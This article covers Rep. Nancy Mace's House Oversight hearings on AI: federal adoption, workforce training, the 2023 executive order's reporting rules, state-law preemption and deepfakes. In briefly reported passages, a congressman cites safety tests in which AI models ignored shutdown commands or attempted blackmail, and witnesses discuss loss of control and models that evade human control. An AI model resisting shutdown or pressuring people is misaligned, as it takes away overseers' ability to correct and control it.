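# Nancy Mace's House Oversight hearings on AI and her deepfake bills

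## Nancy Mace, her subcommittee and the government's own use of AI

Nancy Mace, a Republican, has represented South Carolina's 1st district, on the coast around Charleston, in the US House of Representatives since January 2021. In 1999 she became the first woman to graduate from the Corps of Cadets at The Citadel, the state's military college, and she sat in the South Carolina legislature from 2018 to 2020. In 2023 she became chair of the House Oversight Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation ("the subcommittee"). There she held hearings on the risks of AI, federal agencies' use of it, President Biden's AI policy and deepfakes, which are images, video or sound made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Her bills include several against sexual deepfakes.

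Mace still chaired the subcommittee on June 5, 2025, the date of the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Hearing Examining the Federal Government's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She ran for governor in 2026 and finished a distant fifth in the June Republican primary, according to ABC News' *Nancy Mace's unpredictable career is up in the air after finishing last* (2026). She leaves office in January 2027, according to Raw Story's *Republican Nancy Mace swears revenge on Trump after losing her gubernatorial primary* (2026).

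The subcommittee gathers evidence through hearings, which do not themselves make law. Its members call witnesses, put them under oath, question them for five minutes each, send them written questions afterwards and publish the exchange. The chair and the ranking member, who is the senior member of the minority party, both give opening statements, and the minority can call its own witness. A bill about federal employees can go through the full Oversight Committee to the House floor, but a bill that creates a federal crime goes to the Judiciary Committee. Mace's committee could therefore advance her AI training bill but not her criminal bills on deepfakes.

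The series began with a general hearing in March 2023, which the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023) records. The main hearings were:

- March 8, 2023: "Advances in AI: Are We Ready for a Tech Revolution?"
- September 14, 2023: "How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?"
- November 8, 2023: "Advances in Deepfake Technology"
- December 6, 2023: "White House Policy on AI", on Biden's executive order of that October
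- January 17, 2024: "Toward an AI-Ready Workforce"
- March 12, 2024: "Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes"
- June 5, 2025: "The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", a hearing of the full committee with Mace presiding

### What agencies were doing in 2023

Mace has consistently argued that the government should use more AI, and sooner. In the House Oversight Committee's *Mace to Hold Hearing on Federal Agency Use of AI* (2023), she also warned that "strict guardrails are needed" to protect Americans' privacy and to keep biased algorithms from harming them.

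At the September hearing (House Oversight Committee, *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, 2024), Mace cited an estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte that automating federal employees' tasks could eventually save as much as $41 billion a year in labor. A second study, by the Partnership for Public Service and an IBM research center, had counted 130,000 federal positions whose work AI would probably affect, including 20,000 tax examiners and agents at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Mace asked whether the IRS really needed tens of thousands of new employees when AI could transform or even replace much of its current staff's work. Her suggestion goes well beyond the evidence, because the study counted only jobs that AI would affect, and an agency whose examiners work faster may still want more of them if it has a backlog.

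Her complaint about the law was better supported. The AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to issue guidance on buying and using AI. It also required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the civil service, to find out how many federal employees had AI skills and how many more the government needed. OMB was more than two years late, and OPM was more than one year late. Mace also pointed to a Stanford white paper, which found that many agencies had not posted the lists of AI uses required by an executive order from Donald Trump's first term. The Department of Homeland Security had left an important facial recognition program off its list.

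Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, answered the questions on this. She told Mace that OMB regarded the guidance as a priority and said, "We will get there." A draft existed by December 6, when Mace discussed it in her opening remarks, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Hearing on White House Policy on AI* (2023).

The other two witnesses described what their departments did with AI. Eric Hysen, chief information officer at Homeland Security, told the subcommittee about a car that drove from Mexico to the San Ysidro crossing in California. A machine learning model flagged a suspicious pattern in the car's crossing history. An officer reviewed the flag and sent the car for a second inspection, which found nearly 60 kilograms of fentanyl and 16 of methamphetamine. Hysen also described an operation against online child sexual abuse that identified 311 previously unknown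 victims. Investigators used AI to enhance old images, which gave them new leads. These results are real, but Hysen chose which ones to present, and he gave no figure for how often the border model flags innocent drivers.

Craig Martell, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, was the most cautious of the three. He defined modern AI as "statistics at scale", meaning that a system learns from past data and predicts from it, so every model will sometimes be wrong. He said that if a model labels a school bus as a truck, someone has to be able to catch the error. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked how that could work for a swarm of drones, whose whole advantage is speed. Martell answered that soldiers train with a weapon until they know when it is likely to fail, and that whoever decides to deploy it is responsible for the result.

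Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the ranking member, listed faulty facial recognition, opaque sentencing algorithms, lost jobs and threats to privacy as risks. Mace had already raised bias and privacy herself, so the two differed little on safeguards. The bluntest objection came from Clay Higgins of Louisiana, a Republican guest and former law enforcement officer. He was "strongly against" government use of AI to enforce laws and regulations and worried that it would dull officers' instincts. Hysen assured him that officers make the decisions, with support from the software.

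### Who would run the systems

At the January 2024 hearing on the government's AI workforce, Mace told the witnesses that the Office of Personnel Management had still neither identified the gaps in AI talent nor created a job category for AI work, three years after Congress told it to (House Oversight Committee, *Toward an AI-Ready Workforce*, 2024, transcript). She also cited a national shortage of 700,000 cybersecurity workers and argued that short courses and certificates would fill such gaps faster than degrees.

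Federal contracts often set minimum qualifications for each type of worker. An entry-level cybersecurity analyst, for example, may need a bachelor's degree plus a year of experience, or four years of experience in place of the degree. Timi Hadra, an IBM executive who works with federal agencies, testified that IBM's apprentices are ready to work after six months of training, but the company cannot put them on those contracts. Mace replied that such apprentices might be better qualified than a graduate. More than half of IBM's own US job postings no longer ask for a four-year degree. In October 2023, the House had passed Mace's bill to loosen degree requirements for the government's own cybersecurity jobs.

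Connolly accepted the case for training on the condition that AI "enhance the job, not replace the worker". He cited a 2020 World Economic Forum study, which estimated that machines could disrupt 85 million jobs worldwide by 2025 and create as many as 97 million. In her opening remarks, Mace similarly predicted a lot of job turnover but more jobs in the end. Her remark about IRS hiring four months earlier had suggested the opposite, but nobody mentioned it at the January hearing.

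The minority's witness, Costis Toregas of George Washington University, thought the country lacked more basic things: enough people to teach AI, an agreed way to test whether a worker was ready for it, and standard names for the skills involved. Standardizing those names had taken at least eight years in cybersecurity. William Scherlis of Carnegie Mellon University supported Mace's training bill, but he told Connolly that AI is so attractive that organizations may adopt it without knowing its weaknesses. Undergraduates learn to fool face recognition systems, and a language model can give false answers even when all its training data are correct. On this view, officials need training in when not to use AI as much as in how to use it.

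### Procurement, data and DOGE

By June 2025 Trump was back in office and had withdrawn Biden's order. In her opening statement in the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Mace welcomed this as "a refreshing reversal". She named three barriers to adoption: old computer systems, cumbersome procurement and poorly managed data. She praised a bipartisan bill for transparent and trustworthy government AI, but did not repeat the privacy and bias warnings of 2023.

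Four of the five witnesses wanted faster adoption. Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, objected to the time and expense of FedRAMP, a security certification that cloud services need before agencies can widely use them. Moveworks had spent three and a half years and more than $8.5 million to become "FedRAMP-ready", a stage short of full authorization, including $600,000 on consultants who explained the process. Shah also complained of resellers who add cost and of multi-year contracts that favor large incumbents. He conceded that FedRAMP had taught the company a lot about securing data.

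Linda Miller, a former official of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, and founder of the anti-fraud company TrackLight, said agencies do not know whom they pay. They send grants to states and lose track of the money after that. Federal law and guidance already contained almost 25 AI requirements, and Miller feared that complying with them had slowed adoption. She proposed "regulatory sandboxes", controlled trials in which Congress would suspend some of the rules. Yll Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, argued that the contest with China would depend more on how widely each country used AI than on who had the best models.

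Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cited the largest figure of the day, an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that AI could bring the government productivity gains of up to $532 billion a year by 2028. Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, asked which agencies the money would come from. Thierer named Defense, State and Homeland Security but could not say how much would come from each. Accenture's estimate, like Deloitte's $41 billion, is a forecast by a firm that sells technology services to governments. Thierer also cited a British trial, which is better evidence because it involved civil servants who had used the tools. The estimated saving was two weeks of working time a year.

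The Democrats wanted to talk about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team Elon Musk had led. Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts, speaking as ranking member, said DOGE had reportedly fed Americans' private data into unvetted AI software and deployed Musk's chatbot Grok inside Homeland Security without approval. He moved to subpoena Musk, but the Republicans blocked the motion.

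Bruce Schneier, a Harvard security expert whom the Democrats had invited, gave the argument behind the charge. Agencies hold tax, health, military and personnel records separately, under different rules, and that separation itself protects the data. He testified that DOGE had copied the data out of the agencies, combined them and removed security controls, so the country should assume that hostile states now had copies. Anyone with such records could blackmail an official or a judge, or empty generals' bank accounts at the start of a war.

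Mace did not take up the DOGE charge in her own five minutes and instead pressed for faster data sharing. She complained that Do Not Pay, the Treasury system that checks payees for fraud and error, returns its matches the next business day, while financial technology companies flag fraud in milliseconds. She said agencies were still "swapping spreadsheets" although a March 2025 executive order had directed them to share unclassified records, and that the main IRS taxpayer file still ran on COBOL, a programming language from around 1960 that she had learned in 1999.

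Mace saw the barriers between agencies' data as wasteful, while Schneier saw them as a safeguard. Miller agreed with Mace, arguing that the privacy laws of the 1970s and 1980s stop agencies from comparing records that would expose criminals, who have everyone's data anyway. The two aims can be partly reconciled, since checking one payee against a list of the dead does not require copying whole databases into one place. Schneier allowed that DOGE's goal might be a good one, but he objected to people bypassing the existing controls. He also urged caution with old code, testifying that the story of 150-year-olds drawing Social Security came from someone who misread how the data were encoded.

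Another risk of faster fraud detection is that it can stop legitimate payments in milliseconds. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Summer Lee of Pennsylvania both cited Michigan, where an automated system wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud and the state had to refund $21 million. Schneier suggested letting AI approve the easy benefits cases and sending every refusal to a person, but Mace proposed no such check.

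Eleanor Holmes Norton, the District of Columbia's delegate, told the committee that callers to Social Security were waiting 98 minutes while the agency planned to cut 7,000 more employees and have AI handle calls. Asked whether AI alone could replace federal workers, Miller, a witness for the majority, answered "Absolutely not". Subramanyam, who had been a technology adviser in the Obama White House, said DOGE had fired the whole staff of 18F, an in-house team that helped agencies buy and build modern software. This is the hardest objection for Mace to answer, because it starts from her own premise that the government lacks people who understand the technology.

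Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, cited safety tests in which AI models ignored shutdown commands or tried blackmail, and asked how Congress could urge agencies that handle nuclear security to use such systems. Miller pointed to published frameworks for responsible use, but Perry wanted proof that the systems worked before anyone relied on them.

### The training bill

Mace asked all five witnesses what one change they would make immediately. When Thierer named Mace's own bill, the AI Training Extension Act, she said, "I love that."

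The bill builds on the AI Training Act of 2022, which required OMB to set up a training program on AI's capabilities and risks. That law covers the acquisition workforce, the employees who buy technology and manage contracts. Mace's bill would add supervisors, managers and staff in data and technology jobs. She introduced it in 2023 as the AI Training Expansion Act, H.R. 4503, with Connolly as co-lead. In 2022 Mace, Connolly and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had secured a law that requires agencies to prepare for encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Connolly wanted the new training to be "more than just an AI awareness exercise" and to help employees use the tools to do their jobs better.

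The bill is modest and answers a need that witnesses for both parties described, but its effect will be hard to measure. Scherlis called assessing what people learn from such programs a "hugely challenging" research question, and Mace herself had asked in January 2024 how Congress could make the workforce ready without knowing its present level of skill. Agencies can easily count hours of training, but it is much harder to find out whether a manager then spots a bad system.

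The Oversight Committee had approved the bill by September 2023, but it did not become law before that Congress ended. Mace reintroduced it on June 5, 2025, the day of the hearing, a few weeks after Connolly's death. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, the month Mace leaves the House.

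## How far the government should regulate AI developers

Mace wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly, and she came to oppose most new federal rules for the companies that develop it. Her views were less clear at the subcommittee's first AI hearing on March 8, 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, she opened by calling for "a clear legal framework to hold companies accountable" for the consequences of their AI systems. She then said that ChatGPT had written every word up to that point, so the statement is weak evidence of what she believed.

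Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive who chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, told Mace that developers were not working on anything like the machines in the Terminator films. "Not yet," she replied. She then asked Aleksander Madry, who directed a machine learning center at MIT, whether AI could endanger humanity's existence or whether that was "just science fiction". Madry was not too worried about a Terminator scenario, but he feared that companies would design the new models for profit and maximum adoption, with effects like those of social media, and that children might trust ChatGPT instead of learning to reason.

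The witnesses disagreed about what the government should do. Schmidt wanted American companies to invent the technology, with federal money for basic research, and Congress to limit itself to dealing with misuse. But he also thought platforms should know where their content came from and who their users were, and should publish how their algorithms work. Madry warned against rushed rules but said the government could not leave AI to the large technology companies. He expected a few firms to build the basic models and many others to build products on them, which would make it hard to say who was liable when something went wrong. Scott Crowder of IBM, who spoke mostly about quantum computing, recommended that companies set up their own ethics boards.

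Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, wanted legislation soonest. Answering the question in the hearing's title, she said the country was not ready for a tech revolution because it lacked the necessary laws and public education, and the government lacked the expertise.

In her closing remarks, Mace agreed that the country was not ready and predicted that within five years "AI will be programming AI". Her forecast was a good one. Halfway through that period, another witness told the subcommittee about a joke at AI companies that their engineers no longer write code and only push the AI to fix its bugs.

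### Her case against the 2023 executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies roughly 150 tasks. Most of them concerned particular uses of AI, research or the government's own work. But Section 4.2 required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry to secure supplies for national defense.

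Mace was mild about the order at first. In the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Announces Hearing on White House AI Policy*, she asked for "proper safeguards" against careless or criminal use and warned against overregulation. At the hearing on December 6, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024), she said the order mostly dealt with specific high-risk uses "as opposed to regulating the technology itself". She mentioned the reporting duty without objecting to it.

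Mace's tone had changed by the second hearing, on March 21, 2024. She said that the use of the Defense Production Act "appears to be executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal", according to the transcript, *White House Overreach on AI* (House Oversight Committee, 2024). The executive order was the same as at the first hearing, but in February the attorneys general of 20 states, including South Carolina, had told the Commerce Department that it lacked legal authority for the reporting rules.

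Mace argued that existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection already applied to AI, and that unnecessary new ones could delay life-saving inventions. She wanted Congress to close gaps in the law, as she proposed to do with her bill on AI-altered pornography. In December she had made the same point about bioweapons: "You cannot create bioweapons as it is today. Why would AI be any different?" The objection is that a ban on bioweapons punishes people who make them, but the government would not learn from it that a new model could teach them how. Section 4.2 was meant to provide that kind of warning.

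Mace also thought Congress was right to go slowly, because people were only starting to understand how AI could help or harm them. She thought lawmakers should "first do no harm". In December she had called on the industry to take the lead in defining ethical AI.

The March hearing centered on the legal argument. The Defense Production Act gives the president extraordinary powers in a war or national emergency. Mace said that the country was not at war and that if AI was an emergency, it was a permanent one, so the new powers had no natural end. She cited the attorneys general, who said the Act lets the government promote production but not "gatekeep and regulate emerging technologies".

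Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, argued that the United States already led the world in AI, so there was no shortage for the Defense Production Act to fix. He said that reporting would not produce more AI and that the Act could not replace legislation Congress was still debating. When Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked what goods the executive order directed companies to make, Chilson answered, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information."

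Mace then asked whether the Commerce Department could be trusted with those documents, which would hold the secrets of the most powerful AI systems. Hackers had broken into the email account of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, the year before. Chilson and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said the department could not be trusted. Mace also quoted John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who had warned that the reports would give foreign adversaries a "target list" of American computing facilities. She doubted that officials should judge what counts as disinformation, and cited the Hunter Biden laptop, which former intelligence officers had linked to Russia.

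Mace, who also sits on the House Armed Services Committee, considered losing America's lead to China the biggest national security risk in AI. She feared that reporting requirements would scare off new developers or drive them abroad. Thierer added that the order did not apply to China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which were all investing heavily in AI.

Mace did welcome the order's measures to recruit and keep AI experts, strengthen the government's AI workforce and make it easier for agencies to buy from private AI companies.

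### The case for the order

Connolly, the ranking member, replied that the president had acted because Congress had not. None of the 28 AI bills Chilson had mentioned had become law. That Congress had passed only 31 laws of any kind, and half of them named post offices. Connolly called himself a champion of Congress's powers, but he argued that when one branch fails to act on an urgent subject, another has to. He said the administration had done "what Congress ought to do but is not going to do".

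William Timmons, the South Carolina Republican, answered that a slow Congress does not give the president the right to legislate. Connolly was right that Congress was slow. In September 2026, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills and that Congress was still wrestling with the subject. But Connolly's argument shows that somebody needed to act, and Mace's legal objection was that this particular law did not allow the president to do so.

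Connolly also reminded Mace that witnesses invited by her side had praised the order in December. He read out two quotations from Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, who had called the order and the White House budget office's draft guidance "important steps". He also quoted Kate Goodloe of BSA, a software industry group, who had approved of the order's use of voluntary risk standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

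This praise did not settle the dispute over section 4.2. Goodloe had said that the effects of the reporting duty would depend on how the government carried it out. Ho opposed licensing large models, which he thought would concentrate power in a few companies. He preferred requiring developers to report harm after it happened, as makers of medical devices must. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, would have supported Connolly's case better, but Connolly did not quote him in March. Hammond generally favored light regulation, but he told the December hearing that he was "particularly impressed" by the order's focus on models that could help make biological agents or cyber weapons. He called the order's definition of these models narrow and a "reasonable exception" to the rule that software needs no permission.

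Nicol Turner Lee, who directs technology research at Brookings, was the only witness at the March hearing to defend the order. She called it "preparation" rather than overreach. The order followed the administration's blueprint for an AI bill of rights in 2022, NIST's risk framework in 2023 and voluntary commitments from leading AI companies that July. Many groups had taken part in that work. She said clear expectations would help companies invest, and that China, other countries and individual states would write the rules if Congress did nothing.

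When Mace asked whether developers should have to hand over their test results, Turner Lee said yes, "especially in high stakes". She thought the other witnesses were confusing accountability with government surveillance. Opaque systems already influenced decisions about credit, housing and criminal justice, and people who were turned down could not find out why. Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed and called the charge of overreach absurd.

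These are serious harms, but section 4.2 would have done little about them because it applied to the largest general-purpose models. A bank's credit model or a police department's face recognition system is usually far smaller. Reporting was easier to justify for the dangers Hammond had described, which Turner Lee hardly mentioned.

### What section 4.2 required

The order was narrower than Mace's account of it. Section 4.2 covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that could seriously help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, or that could evade human control. The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Chilson testified that when the order came out, observers understood that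 no existing model had reached the threshold.

Mace told the March hearing that developers had to notify the government if they were "even considering developing new AI systems". Her prepared text, in the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024), reads "powerful new AI systems". Omitting "powerful" matters because the requirement covered only very powerful models. "Considering" is also broader than the requirement's phrase, "demonstrating an intent", though Chilson interpreted that phrase much as she did. He had heard that the government asked some companies for information in mid-December even though no model qualified, and he suggested that the phrase might be the reason.

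Mace's claim that companies had to share secrets "on a daily basis" was wrong. The order required reports "on an ongoing basis", a phrase she used a few minutes later. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports quarterly.

The order required companies to report their training plans, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. Companies did not have to hand over the weights themselves. Until NIST wrote guidance, they had to report tests related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of tools to influence events. Mace had asked about test data on politics and religion. The order mentioned neither, but its wording on influence was vague enough to give her some grounds for concern.

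Her argument about security was stronger. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, and anyone who stole those records would have a list of targets.

The threshold weakens her argument about innovation. She gave the example of a company that photographs the whole earth every day with more than 200 satellites and uses AI to find objects in the pictures. That company would have to report only if it trained one of the largest models in the world. Schmidt had put the cost of building a large language model at $100 million or more in 2023, and the threshold was above all the models then in use, so section 4.2 did not apply to most small start-ups. Chilson argued more convincingly that a growing company might stop short of the threshold to avoid reporting. He also objected that the order defined AI so broadly that agencies could use its other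 sections to regulate ordinary software.

Whether the Defense Production Act authorized section 4.2 was a closer legal question than Mace suggested. Burchett asked whether the government had ever used the Act to extract information from companies, and neither Thierer nor Chilson knew of an earlier case. Both sides left out section 705 of the Act, which lets the president collect information from industry and which the Commerce Department has long used for compulsory surveys of defense suppliers. The government could have defended section 4.2 on that basis. Opponents could have answered that those surveys study the country's production capacity, while section 4.2 set up permanent reporting on safety.

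No court appears to have decided the question, because President Trump withdrew the order on January 20, 2025, before the quarterly reporting rule became final. For the same reason, nobody can say whether regular reporting would have slowed American developers.

### Loss of control, China and state laws

With the order gone, Mace's hearings turned to the future of AI. In the House Oversight Committee's *Chair Mace Announces Bipartisan Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she invited members to watch demonstrations on July 22 by the AI developer Anthropic, the security robot maker Knightscope and Fiddler AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. She wanted Congress to "unleash AI the right way: effectively, responsibly, and without crushing innovation".

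On September 17, 2025, Mace opened a hearing on the future of AI and expressed more concern about extreme outcomes than she had in 2024. Some experts expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental tasks, within a few years, while others thought it was decades away or impossible. In her prepared remarks (House Oversight Committee, *Mace Opens Hearing on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), she said the future was "too important to be left up to chance" and called for solutions "before it's too late".

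Hammond was again a witness, and Mace asked him when AI would build its own successors, a point often called the singularity (House Oversight Committee transcript, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). He expected it within the decade. He cited the research group METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. The figure was then a little over two hours, and he said that on the current trend it would reach a full working day in 8 to 14 months.

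Hammond told Mace he worried most "that we lose control in some manner", either of the systems themselves or of their spread. Mace pictured an AI that could "hack every system, every grid everywhere all at the same time", but she did not propose a rule to prevent it. Hammond recommended that the government monitor the most advanced AI in real time and get early access to new developments, so that it would not be "the last one to know". Section 4.2 was meant to give the government some of that information, but nobody at the hearing mentioned it.

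Turner Lee wanted more regulation than Hammond but was more skeptical about artificial general intelligence and threats to human existence. She wanted rules against discrimination, fraud and the misuse of personal data, which were already hurting people. Mace shared more of Hammond's fears than Turner Lee's, but she did not support new duties for developers as a result. There is no known 2026 statement by Mace on superintelligence, a pause in development or outside audits of AI companies.

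Hammond's testimony at the September hearing also complicated her argument that competition with China calls for less regulation. He said China was level with the United States in talent and far ahead in building power plants, so America's main advantage was its advanced chips. To keep that advantage, he wanted more government control over what American companies sell. He supported a bill to give American buyers first refusal on chips bound for China, and told Mace about another that would require chips to carry location checks. He said smugglers had moved $1 billion worth of one new series of chips. Mace asked whether the first bill had a House version and who was behind the second, but did not endorse either.

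The other main dispute was over state laws. Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, asked Congress to suspend enforcement of state and local AI laws for ten years. She said legislators in all 50 states had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and small companies could not keep up with them. Mace said states' rights had to be balanced against innovation, but she sided with Fabrizio, saying "it is a Federal issue because it is commerce across state lines."

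Her voting record is weak evidence of the same position. In May 2025 she voted for the House version of Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium among many other provisions. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

Turner Lee opposed federal limits on state AI laws. She said states had enacted more than a hundred AI measures since January, and that their attorneys general were trying to "keep our grandmothers safe from AI", not to compete with China. Some Republicans also had doubts. At the March 2024 hearing, Eric Burlison of Missouri had asked whether it would be better to let the states experiment while so little was known.

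Everyone in this argument saw some drawback in a patchwork of state laws, and even Turner Lee had warned of one in 2024. They differed over what should protect people until Congress passed a national law. Mace's position is hard to defend because she had also urged Congress to take its time. If Congress moved slowly during a long moratorium, people would be left with only the general laws she had cited in 2024, which she had acknowledged had gaps.

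The moratorium's supporters tried again in November 2025, when Republicans promoted language to block the enforcement of state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Trump then warned states not to regulate AI, but six months later more and more were doing so, ABC News reported in June in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

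## What the deepfake hearings heard, and where the witnesses disagreed

Mace opposed most new rules for AI developers but wanted laws against people who misuse AI, and deepfakes were her main example. Her first deepfake hearing, in November 2023, covered the technology, and the second, in March 2024, covered sexual images and the law.

In her opening statement in November, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024), Mace said deepfakes could improve video games and help medical research. She said they could also be used for fraud, intellectual property theft and enemy propaganda, such as a fake video of Ukraine's president telling his troops to lay down their arms. She did not want to ban every synthetic image that offends someone.

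She also warned of the "liar's dividend", the advantage that liars gain when people think anything could be fake. She again cited the Hunter Biden laptop, a weak example because that dispute had nothing to do with AI. Mounir Ibrahim, an executive at the image authentication company Truepic, gave a more relevant example from his years as an American diplomat. In Damascus he saw protesters risk beatings to film violence on their phones. Similar footage from other conflicts later reached the UN Security Council, where hostile governments called it fake.

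### Detecting and labeling fakes

David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who had managed research for the Pentagon, put the reliability of deepfake detectors at "80, 85% maybe". Whenever researchers release a new detector, forgers can use AI to hide the traces it looks for. Even a detector that was right 99.9 percent of the time would raise too many false alarms on a large platform, since it would misjudge a million items in every billion. Spencer Overton, a George Washington University law professor and the Democrats' witness, added that early studies had found higher error rates for videos of people of color.

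Ibrahim favored labels. His company, Truepic, belongs to a coalition whose standard attaches a record to a picture or recording when a phone or an AI tool makes it. The record can include the time, the place and any later edits. The Republican William Timmons asked whether Congress could require such labels. Doermann answered that people who make malicious fakes would ignore the rule and can forge the data. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organization WITNESS, wanted labels to show how someone made a picture but not who made it, because governments could otherwise use them to track down satirists.

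Gregory also pointed out that neither detectors nor labels do much about sexual deepfakes. A fake nude picture can humiliate a woman even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

This is a serious limit, because most known deepfake videos are sexual. Connolly cited a study that put the share at 96 percent, and in March he cited a newer one that put it at 98 percent. Overton testified that women were the main subjects of 99 percent of deepfake pornography. The studies covered videos posted online, not cloned voices in telephone scams or pictures students send each other. Overton also reported a 464 percent increase in pornographic deepfake videos within a year, according to Miller's *Transcript* (2023). Overton saw these videos as harassment meant to silence women in public life.

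Both Doermann and Gregory wanted more federal research on detection. At the March hearing, Connolly accused House Republicans of obstructing it. Two weeks earlier, Jim Jordan of Ohio, chairman of the Judiciary Committee, had subpoenaed the National Science Foundation for documents about its deepfake research. Connolly said that research stemmed from a law Republicans had championed in 2019. Jordan had also targeted the Stanford Internet Observatory, whose researchers had recently found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in a public data set for training image generators.

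No Republican at the hearing replied. Connolly himself said Jordan's investigators believed that federal work against disinformation had become a way to censor "certain viewpoints". A subpoena for documents may scare researchers away, but it does not stop a research program. Connolly gave no example of a project that had ended.

### The Westfield case

At the March hearing, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (2024), Mace said she spoke as a rape survivor and the mother of a 14-year-old girl. She had also recently learned of apparent secret recordings of more than a dozen women in her district.

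Dorota Mani testified about Westfield High School in New Jersey, a case Mace had mentioned in November. In October 2023, Mani's daughter learned that classmates had used AI to make nude pictures of her and several other girls. By Mani's account, the school announced the girls' names over the intercom but quietly took all but one of the boys out of class. When the vice principal questioned her daughter, the girl asked for a counselor and did not get one. Administrators told the family that the pictures were gone, although they had never seen them.

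Police interviewed the boys without their parents, which Mani said made their statements inadmissible in court. She was still waiting for the outcome of a harassment complaint from November, which the school should have resolved within ten days. The only punishment was a one-day suspension for one boy. Nobody from the school testified, so the subcommittee heard only Mani's side. She contrasted Westfield with a Beverly Hills middle school that had just expelled five students over a similar incident.

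Much of what Mani described was the school's failure, and a federal criminal law would not have changed how staff treated the girls. The school's conduct rules still mentioned pagers and Walkmans but not AI. Mani wanted new school policies as well as laws, and she wanted Congress to involve the web hosts and payment companies that help such images spread. Nobody at the hearing discussed how a federal criminal law would apply to schoolboys, whom federal prosecutors rarely charge.

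### Reports of AI-generated child abuse images

John Shehan of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports of suspected abuse to the police, supplied the main figures. NCMEC's CyberTipline received more than 36 million reports in 2023, of which 4,700 involved generative AI. Some users had asked chatbots how to abuse a child. Others had altered existing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or turned ordinary photographs from children's social media accounts into nude pictures. Offenders also used such fakes to blackmail the children in them.

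More than 70 percent of the reports on AI-generated CSAM came from platforms other than the AI services. Shehan praised OpenAI's efforts but said that Stability AI, which owns the image generator Stable Diffusion, had not even registered to send reports.

Carl Szabo, general counsel of NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, was more favorable to the industry. When Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, later asked in writing which AI models had guardrails against producing CSAM, Szabo (2024) answered, "All of them." That answer is hard to reconcile with Shehan's testimony about a Wisconsin man whom Facebook reported after he used Stable Diffusion to make such images and sent them to a minor.

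AI-related reports rose to 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The center had first announced 1.5 million for 2025 in *The Work Never Stops* (2026), but 1.1 million of those came from Amazon, which had automatically scanned public web data before training its models on it. After employees reviewed the results, Amazon concluded that 99.6 percent were false alarms and withdrew 1,093,671 reports.

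The remaining 400,000 include any report with a link to generative AI. More than 12,000 concerned CSAM in training data, and more than 200,000 had too little information to show how anyone had used AI. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a narrower count of more than 182,000 reports of offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM. Shehan's 4,700 was also a broad count, so the fair comparison is with the 400,000.

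Reports of all kinds fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because the center began to bundle reports of the same viral material, according to Fight the New Drug, an advocacy group. The total for 2025 was 21.3 million. AI was therefore involved in about one in 7,700 reports in 2023 and about one in 50 in 2025, although bundling exaggerates the increase. Better record-keeping may also have added to the increase, since the center's form had no box for AI-generated files until October 2023. Companies still seldom use the box. They marked about 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated from 2023 through 2025, while the center's staff identified more than 158,000. This supports Shehan's complaint that the industry was doing too little.

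### Whether existing law was enough

The main disagreement in March was between Szabo and Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, whom the Democrats had invited. Szabo said AI was already "heavily regulated", because laws against fraud, harassment and defamation apply whatever tool an offender uses. He thought the country mostly needed to enforce those laws.

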